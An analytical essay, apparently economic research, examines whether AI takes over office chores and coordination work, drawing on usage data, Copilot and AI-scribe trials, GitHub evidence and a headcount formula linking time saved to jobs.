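An activity $j$ counts only if its share of use ($f_j$) is at least 0.05 per cent. Its contribution is the AI's task completion rate ($c_j$), times the share of conversations in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_j$), times the activity's importance in the occupation ($w_{ij}$). Tomlinson and colleagues compute this once for goals and once for actions, and average the two.

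Information and record clerks scored 0.33. Secretaries and financial clerks scored 0.24, the same as business operations specialists, a group that includes project management specialists. Engineers scored 0.22, lawyers 0.17, managers in operations specialties 0.14 and top executives 0.11. Clerks scored higher than the managers they support, which fits the argument from chores. But computer occupations, which require expertise, scored 0.29, higher than secretaries.

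Some of the results are hard to believe. Baggage porters and bellhops scored 0.30, while legal support workers, the group that includes paralegals, scored 0.06, the same as helpers in the construction trades. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that the scores depend strongly on the 0.05 per cent threshold and that comparisons between occupations mean more than the scores themselves, but the paralegals' score looks wrong even relative to other occupations. The data also come from a consumer chatbot in 2024, before agents could open a calendar or send an invitation.

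Google's ATLAS study analysed 14.65 million interactions with the company's AI products, according to Axios (2026), and found that use was broad but shallow. Google reports that in the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21 per cent of tasks. They used it for more than 75 per cent of tasks in only 3 per cent of occupations, including human resources specialists and document management specialists, who do a lot of administration.

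ATLAS also separates routine from non-routine mental work. TechInformed reports that users tried to have the AI do the whole task in more than a quarter of interactions about routine mental tasks, but in less than a tenth of those about non-routine ones. Non-routine mental tasks still made up almost 65 per cent of work-related use, compared with about 35 per cent of the tasks in O\*NET.

### Do people use AI for their chores?

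The most direct evidence on chores comes from Claude Cowork, an agent that Anthropic launched in January 2026 for office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorts 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 into 20 categories. The largest category, business processes and operations, accounted for 33.4 per cent of sessions and covers tasks such as combining scattered updates into one report, building onboarding checklists and reconciling spreadsheets. Writing drafts, slide decks and proposals came second with 16.4 per cent. Anthropic adds the two shares together and concludes that about half of all use is "the work around the work", tasks that many jobs involve but that are rarely anyone's core responsibility.

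The data do not fully support that conclusion. The classifier recorded tasks but not who did them, and reconciling spreadsheets is core work for an accountant, as writing posts is for a marketer. Finance, marketing and human resources had no categories of their own, so much of their core work was probably counted under business operations. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably helps explain the category's size. The company also has a commercial interest in the product, and its figures measure shares of sessions rather than hours. The findings still show that people who have an agent give it a great deal of administrative work. Meetings made up only 1.8 per cent of sessions, though scheduling may have been counted in other categories.

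Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey that addresses more directly whether AI replaces other people's labour. In July 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common knowledge-work tasks. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The share of respondents who said this was 7.1 per cent for data analysis, 5.7 per cent for reading work documents and 5.3 per cent for maintaining records.

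Of the ten tasks, maintaining records is the closest to shit work, and it had the lowest use of AI. Of the people who do it, 25 per cent used AI for it, compared with 46 per cent for data analysis and 57 per cent for designing software and computer systems. Older software may already do the easy part of record-keeping, or the records may be in systems that employees can't connect to an AI tool. People therefore don't seem to use AI most for their dullest tasks. The survey covers tasks, not occupations, so it can't be used to compare clerks and managers directly.

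AI usually did only part of the work. People reported saving time on 37 per cent of the tasks it assisted with and 53 per cent of those it did mostly or entirely. About one in six tasks took longer. Epoch AI notes that the link between delegation and time saved has several possible explanations. For example, people may hand over more of the tasks that AI is already good at. A U.S. Census Bureau survey (2026) also suggests modest savings. Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter said it had saved them less than an hour, and 31 per cent said one to two hours.

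The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to records of their Claude sessions (Anthropic, 2026). These users thought AI could do a larger share of their tasks than observed exposure suggests, but a smaller share than the theoretical ratings suggest. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

Managers were 23 per cent of the respondents, but management tasks were only 4 per cent of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Those could be chores, which would fit the argument, or tasks such as writing code or analysing a market. The survey is a poor guide to clerical workers because regular Claude users are an unusual group. Only 12 per cent of the linked respondents were women, whereas clerical jobs are an important source of women's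 employment (Gmyrek and colleagues, 2023).

### Paperwork and other people's answers

Testing AI agents can show whether they finish the work, which ratings and usage records don't reliably show. The best agents now complete most of the tasks that Vidgen and colleagues based on role-played office projects, and those tasks are harder than most paperwork.

But all the colleagues' messages in the test are written in advance. An agent has to find the email explaining how the client wants the figures, but doesn't have to get anyone to write it. The score therefore applies to self-contained paperwork, including paperwork that draws on old correspondence, and not to chasing, persuading or negotiating. Testing those would require colleagues who can reply late, misunderstand the question or refuse.

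An agent can arrange a meeting in seconds if everyone's calendar is open and accurate. If it needs replies from five people, each with an 80 per cent chance of answering within a day, the chance of having all five by tomorrow is $0.8^5$, or about a third, however fast the agent is. The human assistant who used to send the messages still saves time, because waiting for a reply isn't work, but somebody has to deal with anyone who never answers. The chance would rise if the five people had agents that could answer for them. That would require several people to change their habits, and Eloundou and colleagues' raters found that kind of change difficult to judge.

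Some tasks can be automated even though they need an answer from a person. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) describes automated support for payment and billing problems as common among businesses that build Claude into their own software. Agents are likely to take over this kind of exchange well before they take over chasing a colleague for a late report. A customer with a billing problem has a reason to reply, and the question is usually narrow, while the colleague may prefer not to reply or may have promised the time to another project.

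*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already take part in the company's Slack conversations and schedule meetings. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. But Anthropic has reorganised its work around its own product, which few offices have done.

### What the scores leave out

Exposure measures assess what is technically feasible for AI to do. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed these measures and criticised them for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt AI.

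When a firm automates a chore, connecting the AI agent to its systems and checking the agent's work will probably cost more than the computing. In the June Economic Index, Anthropic measured how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, different kinds of output needed. A typical explanation took about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, while building an app took more than three times as many. Reminders and short summaries probably need relatively few.

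Checking AI output can use up much of the time saved. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that reading everything their agents produced would take Anthropic's non-technical employees half of their working week. Instead of reading everything, the employees spend time building tools to monitor the agents, which the study calls "meta-work". In Epoch AI's survey, people used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. The outputs may have been good, or people may not have looked closely. A typing error in an internal summary does little harm, but a wrong bank account number in a supplier's record can cost more than a year of data entry.

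Firms also limit what an agent may do. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic lists legal constraints, software requirements and human verification among the reasons why use lags behind capability. Many office tasks have similar limits. An agent can prepare a payment, but company rules may require a named employee to approve it. An agent that manages a director's calendar may need to read messages about redundancies or a merger, and the director may not want to allow that. In these cases the exposure score can overstate how much of the task the firm will hand over, even if it is accurate for the clerical part.

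Some tasks are also hard to automate because they depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned ones that need judgement and awareness of context, and the more experienced were also more likely to mention building trust and managing people. Their explanation is plausible, though they have an interest in believing it. For example, a veteran assistant may know that the director will take a call from one particular client during a board meeting, even though that rule isn't in any calendar.

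Many estimates of AI's benefits come from experiments, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of the experimental studies they reviewed dealt with simple tasks. They classify a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four counts: the knowledge it needs, the vagueness of its goal, its dependence on other tasks, and the context it requires. By this standard, filing an expense claim is simple, while getting two teams to agree on a deadline is complex even if it takes only three short messages.

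Finally, adding up ratings assumes that tasks are independent, which economists who see tasks as complements reject. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if occupations don't break down neatly into tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues make a similar point about the "connecting glue" between tasks, which has its own value but isn't on any task list.

Errors can pass from one task to the next. The executive assistant in the example can't book the flight until the meeting has a date, and a wrong date makes the hotel booking wrong too. An agent that gets each of ten linked steps right 97 per cent of the time gets all ten right only 74 per cent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

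Workers also learn things in one task that they need for another. By arranging meetings, the assistant learns who is impatient, which projects are in trouble and who has cancelled twice, and needs that knowledge to decide who gets the director's time. If an AI agent takes over the scheduling, the assistant gains twelve hours a week but may get worse at making those decisions.

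## What happened to email, meetings and project management when AI arrived

Usage records show what people ask AI to do, but finding out whether they end up with more time requires comparing people who have the tool with similar people who don't. Microsoft arranged such a comparison between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers at 66 large firms.

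The tool was Microsoft 365 Copilot, then a new assistant inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs. It could summarise long email threads, flag messages that needed an answer, draft replies and list follow-up items from video meetings. No firm could buy more than 300 licences, so most staff went without. Each firm recruited at least twice as many workers as it had licences for the study. The licences were assigned at random, and the firm agreed to keep the two groups unchanged for six months. Microsoft's software logged when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, but the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote.

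### Email

Before the experiment, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a Copilot licence reduced this by 1.3 hours, and using Copilot regularly reduced it by 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent.

The figure of 1.3 hours is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone who was due a licence with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used Copilot. About one licence holder in ten never opened it, and the average one used it in 41 per cent of weeks. Use depended heavily on the employer, with firm averages ranging from 6 to 75 per cent of weeks.

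The figure of 3.6 hours is for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues couldn't simply compare them with the workers who had no licence, because keen users may have been unusual to begin with. They relied on the random draw instead. Their two estimates imply that a licence turned about 36 in every 100 workers into regular users. If those 36 account for all the time saved, each of them saved

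$$\frac{1.29 \text{ hours}}{0.36} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours}.$$

The 3.6-hour figure is probably too high, because the calculation attributes all the time saved to regular users, and people who used Copilot in only a third of the weeks may also have saved some. For a firm that hands out licences and changes nothing else, 1.3 hours is the better estimate.

The table shows the main weekly results. An asterisk marks effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

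| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Email threads answered | 13.56 | −0.10* | −0.24* |
| Hours in email-free blocks of 30 minutes or more | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08* | +0.19* |
| Hours in recurring meetings | 2.32 | +0.03* | +0.06* |

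People answered about as many threads as before, and no more slowly, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting their inboxes. But the size of the saving depends on what counts as time on email. In this study an email session ends only after 15 minutes without opening another message, so if someone opens a message, works on a budget for ten minutes and opens another, those ten minutes count as email.

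*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, counted only the time people spent reading messages. By that measure, the average worker spent under three hours a week on email, and Copilot users saved about half an hour. This leaves out writing, so it understates the saving. But the 3.6 hours probably includes time that people were already spending on other work. Regular users dealt with their email in fewer sittings, which lowers the session total even if each message takes as long as before. An analyst may welcome four more hours without interruptions, but this does not reduce the labour the firm needs by four hours.

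### Meetings

Participants used Copilot more in their meeting software than in any other program, yet spent just as long in meetings. One possible reason is that teams do more of their work in meetings when meetings get better. If software takes the notes, a team may decide to brainstorm live instead of passing a document around, and so spend the time saved in one meeting on another.

Dillon and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that workers can change how they read and answer email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and few companies in 2023 had any plan for reorganising work around it.

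The data give this explanation some support. If teams had been shifting work into meetings, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but time in recurring meetings barely moved. Licence holders joined late or left early slightly more often, which a person can do alone. Meeting time did not fall in teams with more Copilot users either, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because even in those teams an average of only 37 per cent of close colleagues had a licence. The overall average also hides differences between firms. In the earlier analysis, about as many firms had a significant fall in meeting time as a significant rise.

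The results for documents fit less well with the idea that one person can't change work that requires coordination. Regular users finished documents with co-authors about three days sooner, a reduction of 25 per cent, while the ones they wrote alone took as long as before. A good part of writing with colleagues consists of keeping up with their edits. Each person does this glue work alone, so Copilot can help with it whether or not the co-authors have it.

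Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, and the firms had volunteered to be early adopters. Both facts are reasons to be cautious about the email result, but they make the lack of any effect on meetings more convincing. The study didn't measure total working time, but Danish data on AI chatbots show no measurable effect on hours or pay.

### Project management

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Its assistant, GitHub Copilot, is a separate product that suggests code as the programmer types. When GitHub began selling it to the public for \$10 a month in June 2022, it gave free access to maintainers of popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. GitHub used a secret ranking to decide which projects qualified.

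Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, used the cut-off in this ranking as a natural experiment. Developers just inside the cut-off should be much like those just outside it, except that they got Copilot free. Developers could hardly manipulate their position because nobody outside GitHub knew the formula, and the researchers found no suspicious cluster just inside the cut-off.

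Free access raised coding's share of a developer's recorded activity by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44 to 49 per cent. Project management's share fell by 10 points, from about 40 to 30 per cent. Summaries often give the relative changes instead (a 12 per cent rise and a 25 per cent fall), as LaMontagne does in *Beyond Productivity*. "Project management" here, much of which is glue work, means handling and assigning the problems that users report, planning, and reviewing other people's code.

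Copilot did none of this. It helped with the coding, which is core work, and Hoffmann and colleagues use a small model to show why that could affect everything else. A developer has a limited capacity $\omega$ to divide between coding and project management. If a unit of project management costs 1 and a unit of coding costs $p$, the amount of project management the developer chooses is

$$m = \frac{\omega}{1 + \dfrac{\beta_c}{\beta_m}\, p^{\,1-\sigma}}$$

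where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_m$ are the weights the developer puts on coding and project management, and $\sigma$ is how readily the developer swaps one for the other. Copilot lowers $p$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, project management falls. If $\sigma$ is below 1, it rises, as it might on a project where every new piece of code needs another review. The theory allows either outcome, and the data pointed to a fall.

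The apparent reason is that developers asked Copilot questions they would otherwise have put to other people. Those with free access worked alongside 17 fewer people, compared with a baseline of 22. They added more code directly and made slightly fewer "pull requests", in which a programmer asks a project's maintainer to review and accept a change. They also asked for fewer reviews and assigned fewer problems to others. Some of this happened because they changed projects: they tried about 15 more projects that were new to them and moved towards smaller ones. If a large project they left still needed coordinating, somebody else may have had to do it.

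The size of the effect is hard to believe. Free access led only about six more developers in every hundred to try Copilot in the first year. For those six to lower the average share of project management by ten points, each would have to cut their own share by more than 160 points, and a share can't fall by more than 100. The two estimates use the data differently, and developers without Copilot may have had less to coordinate because their collaborators had it. But some other difference between the two sides of the cut-off probably contributed. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same shift towards coding with two other statistical methods, so the evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

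There are other reasons not to treat a ten-point change as four hours of a forty-hour week. The study counted actions, so closing a reported problem with one click counted as much as a long review. It also covered only public projects, although nearly half of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the developer did no work on them. The effect on project management peaked in the third quarter and later settled at less than a third of that level, perhaps partly because GitHub rechecks who qualifies after a year.

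### Doctors' notes

Randomised trials have tested AI on a task closer to pure paperwork, writing up visits to the doctor. An "ambient scribe" listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Doctors need their medical training to check the note but not to type it.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. One group was given Microsoft's AI scribe, another was given Nabla's, and the rest worked as usual. Nabla's scribe reduced the time doctors spent on their notes by 9.5 per cent compared with usual care, while Microsoft's had no significant effect. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15 per cent of those who had one never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

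*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises another randomised trial, in which 66 practitioners spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on documentation. The trial ran for 24 weeks, and AI helped write 38 per cent of its 71,487 notes, according to Consultant360.

Trials of this kind may overstate the saving. *A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods in Outpatient Care* (Olsson, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2026) examined four American trials, including the one with 238 doctors. None reported a total that included the time doctors spent editing the AI's drafts before signing them. The participants had also shown an interest, been recommended or had trouble with paperwork. The review rated two of the trials as having a high risk of bias and the other two as having an even higher risk.

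Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations instead of relying on software logs. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient instead of 5.3. Total time per patient was 13.2 minutes instead of 13.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But clinicians made eye contact for 77 per cent of the consultation, up from 70 per cent. The study was small and not randomised, but it suggests that clinicians give some of the time saved on notes to the patient.

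In a larger American study, also not randomised, clinicians using AI scribes spent 10 per cent less time on documentation but only 3 per cent less time in patients' records overall. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that they also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. The researchers suggest in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking notes and answering patients' messages.

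These results fall well short of what AI scribes achieved in a staged test. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation in primary care*, scribes cut documentation time in simulated visits by 69 per cent. In practice, doctors leave the scribe off for most visits and still have other paperwork to do afterwards.

Doctors are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* describes a study in which 86.5 per cent of 252 doctors thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions bore no overall relation to the change in their logged time. Surveys in which office workers estimate how many hours AI saves them may be similarly unreliable. In the trial with 238 doctors, those with Microsoft's scribe reported less exhaustion even though it saved them no measurable time.

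### The work that AI creates

AI also creates chores, most obviously checking its output. Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study of how doctors correct AI-drafted replies to patients. Corrections to clinical interpretations took the longest individually, but corrections to scheduling details took the most time in total because there were so many of them. Arranging appointments is typical shit work, and correcting the AI's scheduling details is a new form of it.

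Errors are more of a problem when the AI draft replaces a good human assistant. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a study in which doctors spent longer on their notes with AI than with human scribes. Lower-quality drafts may be part of the reason. In EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds*, 30 raters scored notes by 18 people above notes by 11 AI tools in all five test cases, without knowing who or what had written them.

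Some of the extra work falls on other people. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports that doctors with AI scribes spent slightly less time writing but produced longer notes for others to read. Offices have the same problem with "workslop", a popular name for AI-written documents that look finished but contain little of use. Suppose AI saves a manager 30 minutes on a report but makes it longer, so that each of its 12 readers needs another three minutes. The readers spend 36 extra minutes in total, so the firm loses six minutes overall.

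The Microsoft experiment provides little evidence that AI greatly increased the number of documents. In the earlier analysis, licence holders started 4.6 per cent more Word documents and read 6 per cent more of their colleagues' unfinished ones. The later analysis, which covered more firms, found no significant rise in completed documents. Licence holders read fewer emails than other workers.

But an experiment of this design would probably miss a rise in email. If licence holders send more messages, their colleagues without licences receive them too, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the increase. Few people had Copilot, and the effect on inboxes could be quite different once everyone in a department can produce a long, polite email in seconds.

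Firms can also shift the checking to somebody else. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme for 66 primary care clinicians in which human assistants reviewed the AI's drafts. The clinicians' after-hours work was 32 per cent above its original level on day 10 but 42 per cent below it by day 50, so a two-week study would have missed the improvement. The clinicians had volunteered, and others might have gained less. The result also leaves out the assistants' hours, which an employer would have to subtract to work out how much labour the AI had saved.

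Supervising agents is a newer job. Clinicians check one note at a time, whereas an office worker with several agents may have to check a reconciled ledger, four draft replies and a rearranged calendar at once. Employees at Anthropic already build tools to monitor their agents instead of reading everything the agents produce. Building such a tool takes more skill than doing the work it monitors, such as filing expense claims.

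### What agents have changed since

In 2023, Copilot could draft a reply or summarise a thread, but the worker still had to act on it. By late 2026, Microsoft's agents could send the email and arrange the meeting themselves. The estimate of 1.3 hours saved a week is probably too low for someone who trusts an agent with most of their routine correspondence. We can't work out how much too low from the 2023–24 experiment, because nobody in it had to supervise an agent.

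Its finding on meetings may be less out of date. An agent that reads five calendars saves time arranging a meeting, but the experiment measured time spent in meetings, and people still have to agree to shorten or cancel those. Many workers also have colleagues who don't use AI for the same work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that people use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers have adopted it.

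An experiment suited to the new tools would give agents to everyone in randomly chosen departments and count everyone's hours, including those of people who check or receive the output. It would show whether the departments hold fewer meetings and whether their members send one another more email. The early studies couldn't measure either effect because they gave the tool to scattered individuals.

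### Doing the coordination or needing less of it

AI has saved time most reliably on tasks where one person could use it without anyone else's cooperation, such as sorting an inbox or typing up a consultation. Much of this is shit work, but people also negotiate with clients by email, and Microsoft's logs didn't separate the two kinds of work.

The effect on glue work has been different. In Microsoft's experiment, people kept the same responsibilities and went to the same meetings. On GitHub, coordination seems to have shrunk because developers needed one another less, not because an AI coordinated them. The same could happen in an office. If AI lets four analysts do the work of six, the number of pairs who may have to keep each other informed falls from 15 to six, even if AI does none of the coordinating.

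Some of the lost contact was useful. The developers whom Hoffmann and colleagues classed as less able, based on measures such as experience and number of followers, shifted furthest away from project management. They may also have learned the most from asking colleagues for help. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, told LaMontagne that working more independently could reduce mentoring and the development of new ideas. An engineer who gets every answer from Copilot also has fewer chances to discover that another team is building the same thing.

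On GitHub, coordination fell after AI had taken over part of the core work. This fits poorly with the argument from chores, which expects AI to take over the coordination and leave the core work to people. A consultancy might reduce status meetings by giving one consultant and an AI the analysis that three consultants used to share, but it would then be automating the analysis, which the argument assumed would still need people.

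## From hours saved to fewer jobs

Whether employers cut jobs when AI saves hours depends partly on demand, since customers may buy so much more of a cheaper service that the firm still needs all its staff. It also depends on whether an employer can combine a few spare hours from many people's weeks into whole jobs to cut.

### A formula for headcount

Take a firm of 100 people that does bookkeeping for small businesses. The staff it needs depends on how many sets of accounts it sells and how many hours each set takes. AI can change both:

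1. AI removes a share $s$ of the hours in each set of accounts. If sales stayed the same, the firm would need $1-s$ times its old staff.
2. Labour is a share $L$ of the firm's costs, so the cost of each set falls by a share $Ls$, assuming the AI itself costs next to nothing.
3. The firm passes the whole saving on, which brings the price down to $1-Ls$ times its old level.
4. Customers buy more. The elasticity of demand, $e$, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If $e$ is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of $(1-Ls)^{-e}$.

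Multiplying the change in hours by the change in sales gives the new headcount $N_1$ as a multiple of the old headcount $N_0$:

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = (1-s)\,(1-Ls)^{-e}$$

Suppose AI saves a fifth of the hours ($s = 0.2$) and labour is 60 per cent of costs ($L = 0.6$). The price then falls by 12 per cent, and the result depends on $e$:

| Elasticity of demand | Sales (100 before) | Staff (100 before) |
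|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 85 |
| 1 | 114 | 91 |
| 1.75 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 129 | 103 |

If each set of accounts takes a fifth less work, the firm needs 25 per cent more sales to keep everyone busy. A 12 per cent price cut raises sales by that much only if the price elasticity of demand is about 1.75.

A common rule of thumb is that automation leads to more hiring when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. Nine of them lose their jobs if customers want no more calculators than before, but the firm hires if cheaper calculators sell in much larger numbers. Imas arrives at the same rule, which is right when labour is the only cost, because the price then falls in proportion to the hours. A bookkeeping firm also pays for offices,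 software and insurance, so the same saving in hours lowers its price by less. For small savings, its employment grows only if the elasticity is above about $1/L$, where $L$ is labour's share of costs. That threshold is 2 for a firm that spends half its money on labour.

### Which services could grow

Without measured elasticities, one can only sort white-collar services by how much more of them customers would probably buy if the price fell. Many companies want a lot of software that they can't justify paying for, so cheaper programming could lead to much more of it. The same may be true of translation, graphic design, and legal advice for people who go without a lawyer. Imas thinks management consulting could also expand if clients got better work for less money.

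Demand for other services has a natural ceiling. A company that must have its accounts audited once a year won't order a second audit because the price fell. The number of tax returns depends on the number of taxpayers, and the number of insurance claims depends mostly on accidents. In these markets $e$ is probably well below 1, so saved hours lead fairly directly to fewer staff.

Demand is more elastic for a single firm than for its whole industry. An accountant who charges 12 per cent less than competitors can win some of their clients, but if all accountants cut their prices by 12 per cent, they still share roughly the same number of tax returns.

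Departments that serve only their own company have even less room to grow. Payroll is the clearest case, because the number of payslips depends on the number of employees. Cheaper payroll can lead to more payslips only if the company cuts its prices, sells more and hires more staff as a result. Suppose payroll staff account for 1 per cent of the company's costs and AI saves a fifth of their hours. The price of the product then falls by 0.2 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 2, sales rise by only 0.4 per cent, and the payroll department still needs almost 20 per cent fewer people.

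Regulators set most of the work of compliance departments, which check that a company follows the law. But how many reports managers and regulators ask for depends partly on how hard the reports are to produce. If an agent can write one overnight, they may ask for one every week. The extra reports would take up some of the saved time, whether or not anyone needed them.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the opposing forces in the formula the displacement effect and the productivity effect. The factor $1-s$ represents the displacement effect, which is the labour that employers no longer need because a machine does some of the tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour that comes from lower costs, and the factor $(1-Ls)^{-e}$ captures the part of it that stays within one service. Customers who pay less for bookkeeping can also spend the difference on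 restaurants or building work, so bookkeeping can shrink without a fall in total employment.

The productivity effect is weak when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology. If AI subscriptions and computing cost half as much as the wages they save, the bookkeeping firm can cut its price by only 6 per cent, and it keeps all its staff only if the elasticity of demand is at least about 3.6. The price cut is the same if AI costs nothing but the owners keep half the saving as profit. With an elasticity of 2, either change turns a 3 per cent rise in headcount into a 9 per cent fall. If the owners keep the whole saving, the price doesn't move and the firm needs 20 fewer people.

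### Ten people with four spare hours

The formula treats labour as something an employer can buy in any quantity. Ten people who each save four hours a week save 40 hours between them, the equivalent of one full-time job, but each still has 36 hours of work to do. To cut a post, the employer has to choose one person and divide that person's 36 hours among the other nine.

Ten payroll clerks who work through the same pile of files could easily combine the hours they save and do the same work with fewer people. This is much harder for an office with one lawyer, one press officer and one person who looks after the Spanish customers, because none of them can take over four hours of another's work. The saved time may also come in pieces too small to use. A Copilot licence saved 1.3 hours a week on email, so freeing up one person's week would take about 30 people who can all share their work.

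Job cuts also depend on team size. Suppose a company has ten teams of four, and AI saves everyone 20 per cent of their hours. If all forty people could pool their work, the company would need only 32 of them. But if people can share work only within their team, each team still has enough for 3.2 people, so it keeps all four. When the saving reaches 25 per cent, each team can manage with three, and the company can cut ten posts. Part-time contracts would make the cuts more gradual. Still, an employer that has cut no jobs after a small saving may cut many after a slightly larger one.

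Busy periods are another obstacle to cutting jobs. If an accounts department needs six people at the end of the month, it can't manage with five just because the second week has become quiet.

### Freelancers as a test case

Employers can buy four fewer hours from a freelancer next week without making anyone redundant, so they don't need to pool time savings across several workers before buying less labour. If firms use AI to buy less labour, the effect should show up early in freelance work.

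Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked for it in payments made through Ramp, Stevens's employer, which handles expenses and bills for American businesses. The data cover firms' payments from 2021 to 2025 to freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the firms that bought work on the marketplaces in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, spent nothing there in the spring of 2025. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent.

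AI spending therefore grew by more than five times as much as marketplace spending fell, so most of the increase can't have been money previously spent on these freelancers. To estimate how much was, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on the marketplaces with firms that had hardly used them. By late 2025 the heaviest users had cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers, although the rounded figures imply about five cents. For the next group of firms the estimate was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

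Despite the title, the study doesn't cover payrolls. A firm that stopped using Upwork because it had hired a designer would look the same in these data as one that had replaced its freelancers with ChatGPT. The three-cent figure also leaves out the wages of the employee who now writes the prompts and checks the results. The heaviest users of a service in one quarter tend to use less of it later, as projects finish. Between the end of 2021 and the months just before ChatGPT's release, these firms' spending on the marketplaces had already fallen significantly.

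The results suggest that firms buy less labour when AI can do some of the work and the firms can cut hours one at a time. But they are weak evidence about demand for salaried staff, whose employers pay for the saved hours anyway.

### What employees do with the time

For salaried staff, the most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks, accountants, lawyers, teachers and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete answers each time. They could link each answer to the Danish tax authorities' monthly records of everyone's pay and hours. Denmark is a good place to look for effects on jobs because employers there can hire and fire cheaply.

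By late 2024, people who had used AI chatbots at work were saving about 3 per cent of their working hours by their own estimates, or a little over an hour in a forty-hour week. The figure was 6.1 per cent for marketing staff, 2.2 per cent for office clerks and 0.7 per cent for teachers. These figures are rough because the researchers calculated them from how often people used the tools and from answers such as "15 to 60 minutes" a day.

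Of the users who saved time, 85 per cent spent at least some of it on other tasks. About 30 per cent spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, perhaps to do it better, and fewer than 10 per cent took longer breaks or more leisure. (People could give more than one answer.) These answers don't rule out job losses, because the "other tasks" could include a backlog, extra work for customers, or the duties of a colleague who left and was never replaced. In the last case the firm employs one fewer person, but the worker who took over the duties would still report spending the saved time on other tasks.

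Some of the other work was new. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote AI, 8 per cent had taken on tasks that didn't exist before, compared with about 17 per cent where employers encouraged AI, trained people or provided a chatbot. Checking AI's output and making sure its use followed the rules accounted for 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks. Another 26 per cent involved fitting AI into existing ways of working, for example by writing a company policy on it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, new tasks can restore some of the demand for labour that automation removes.

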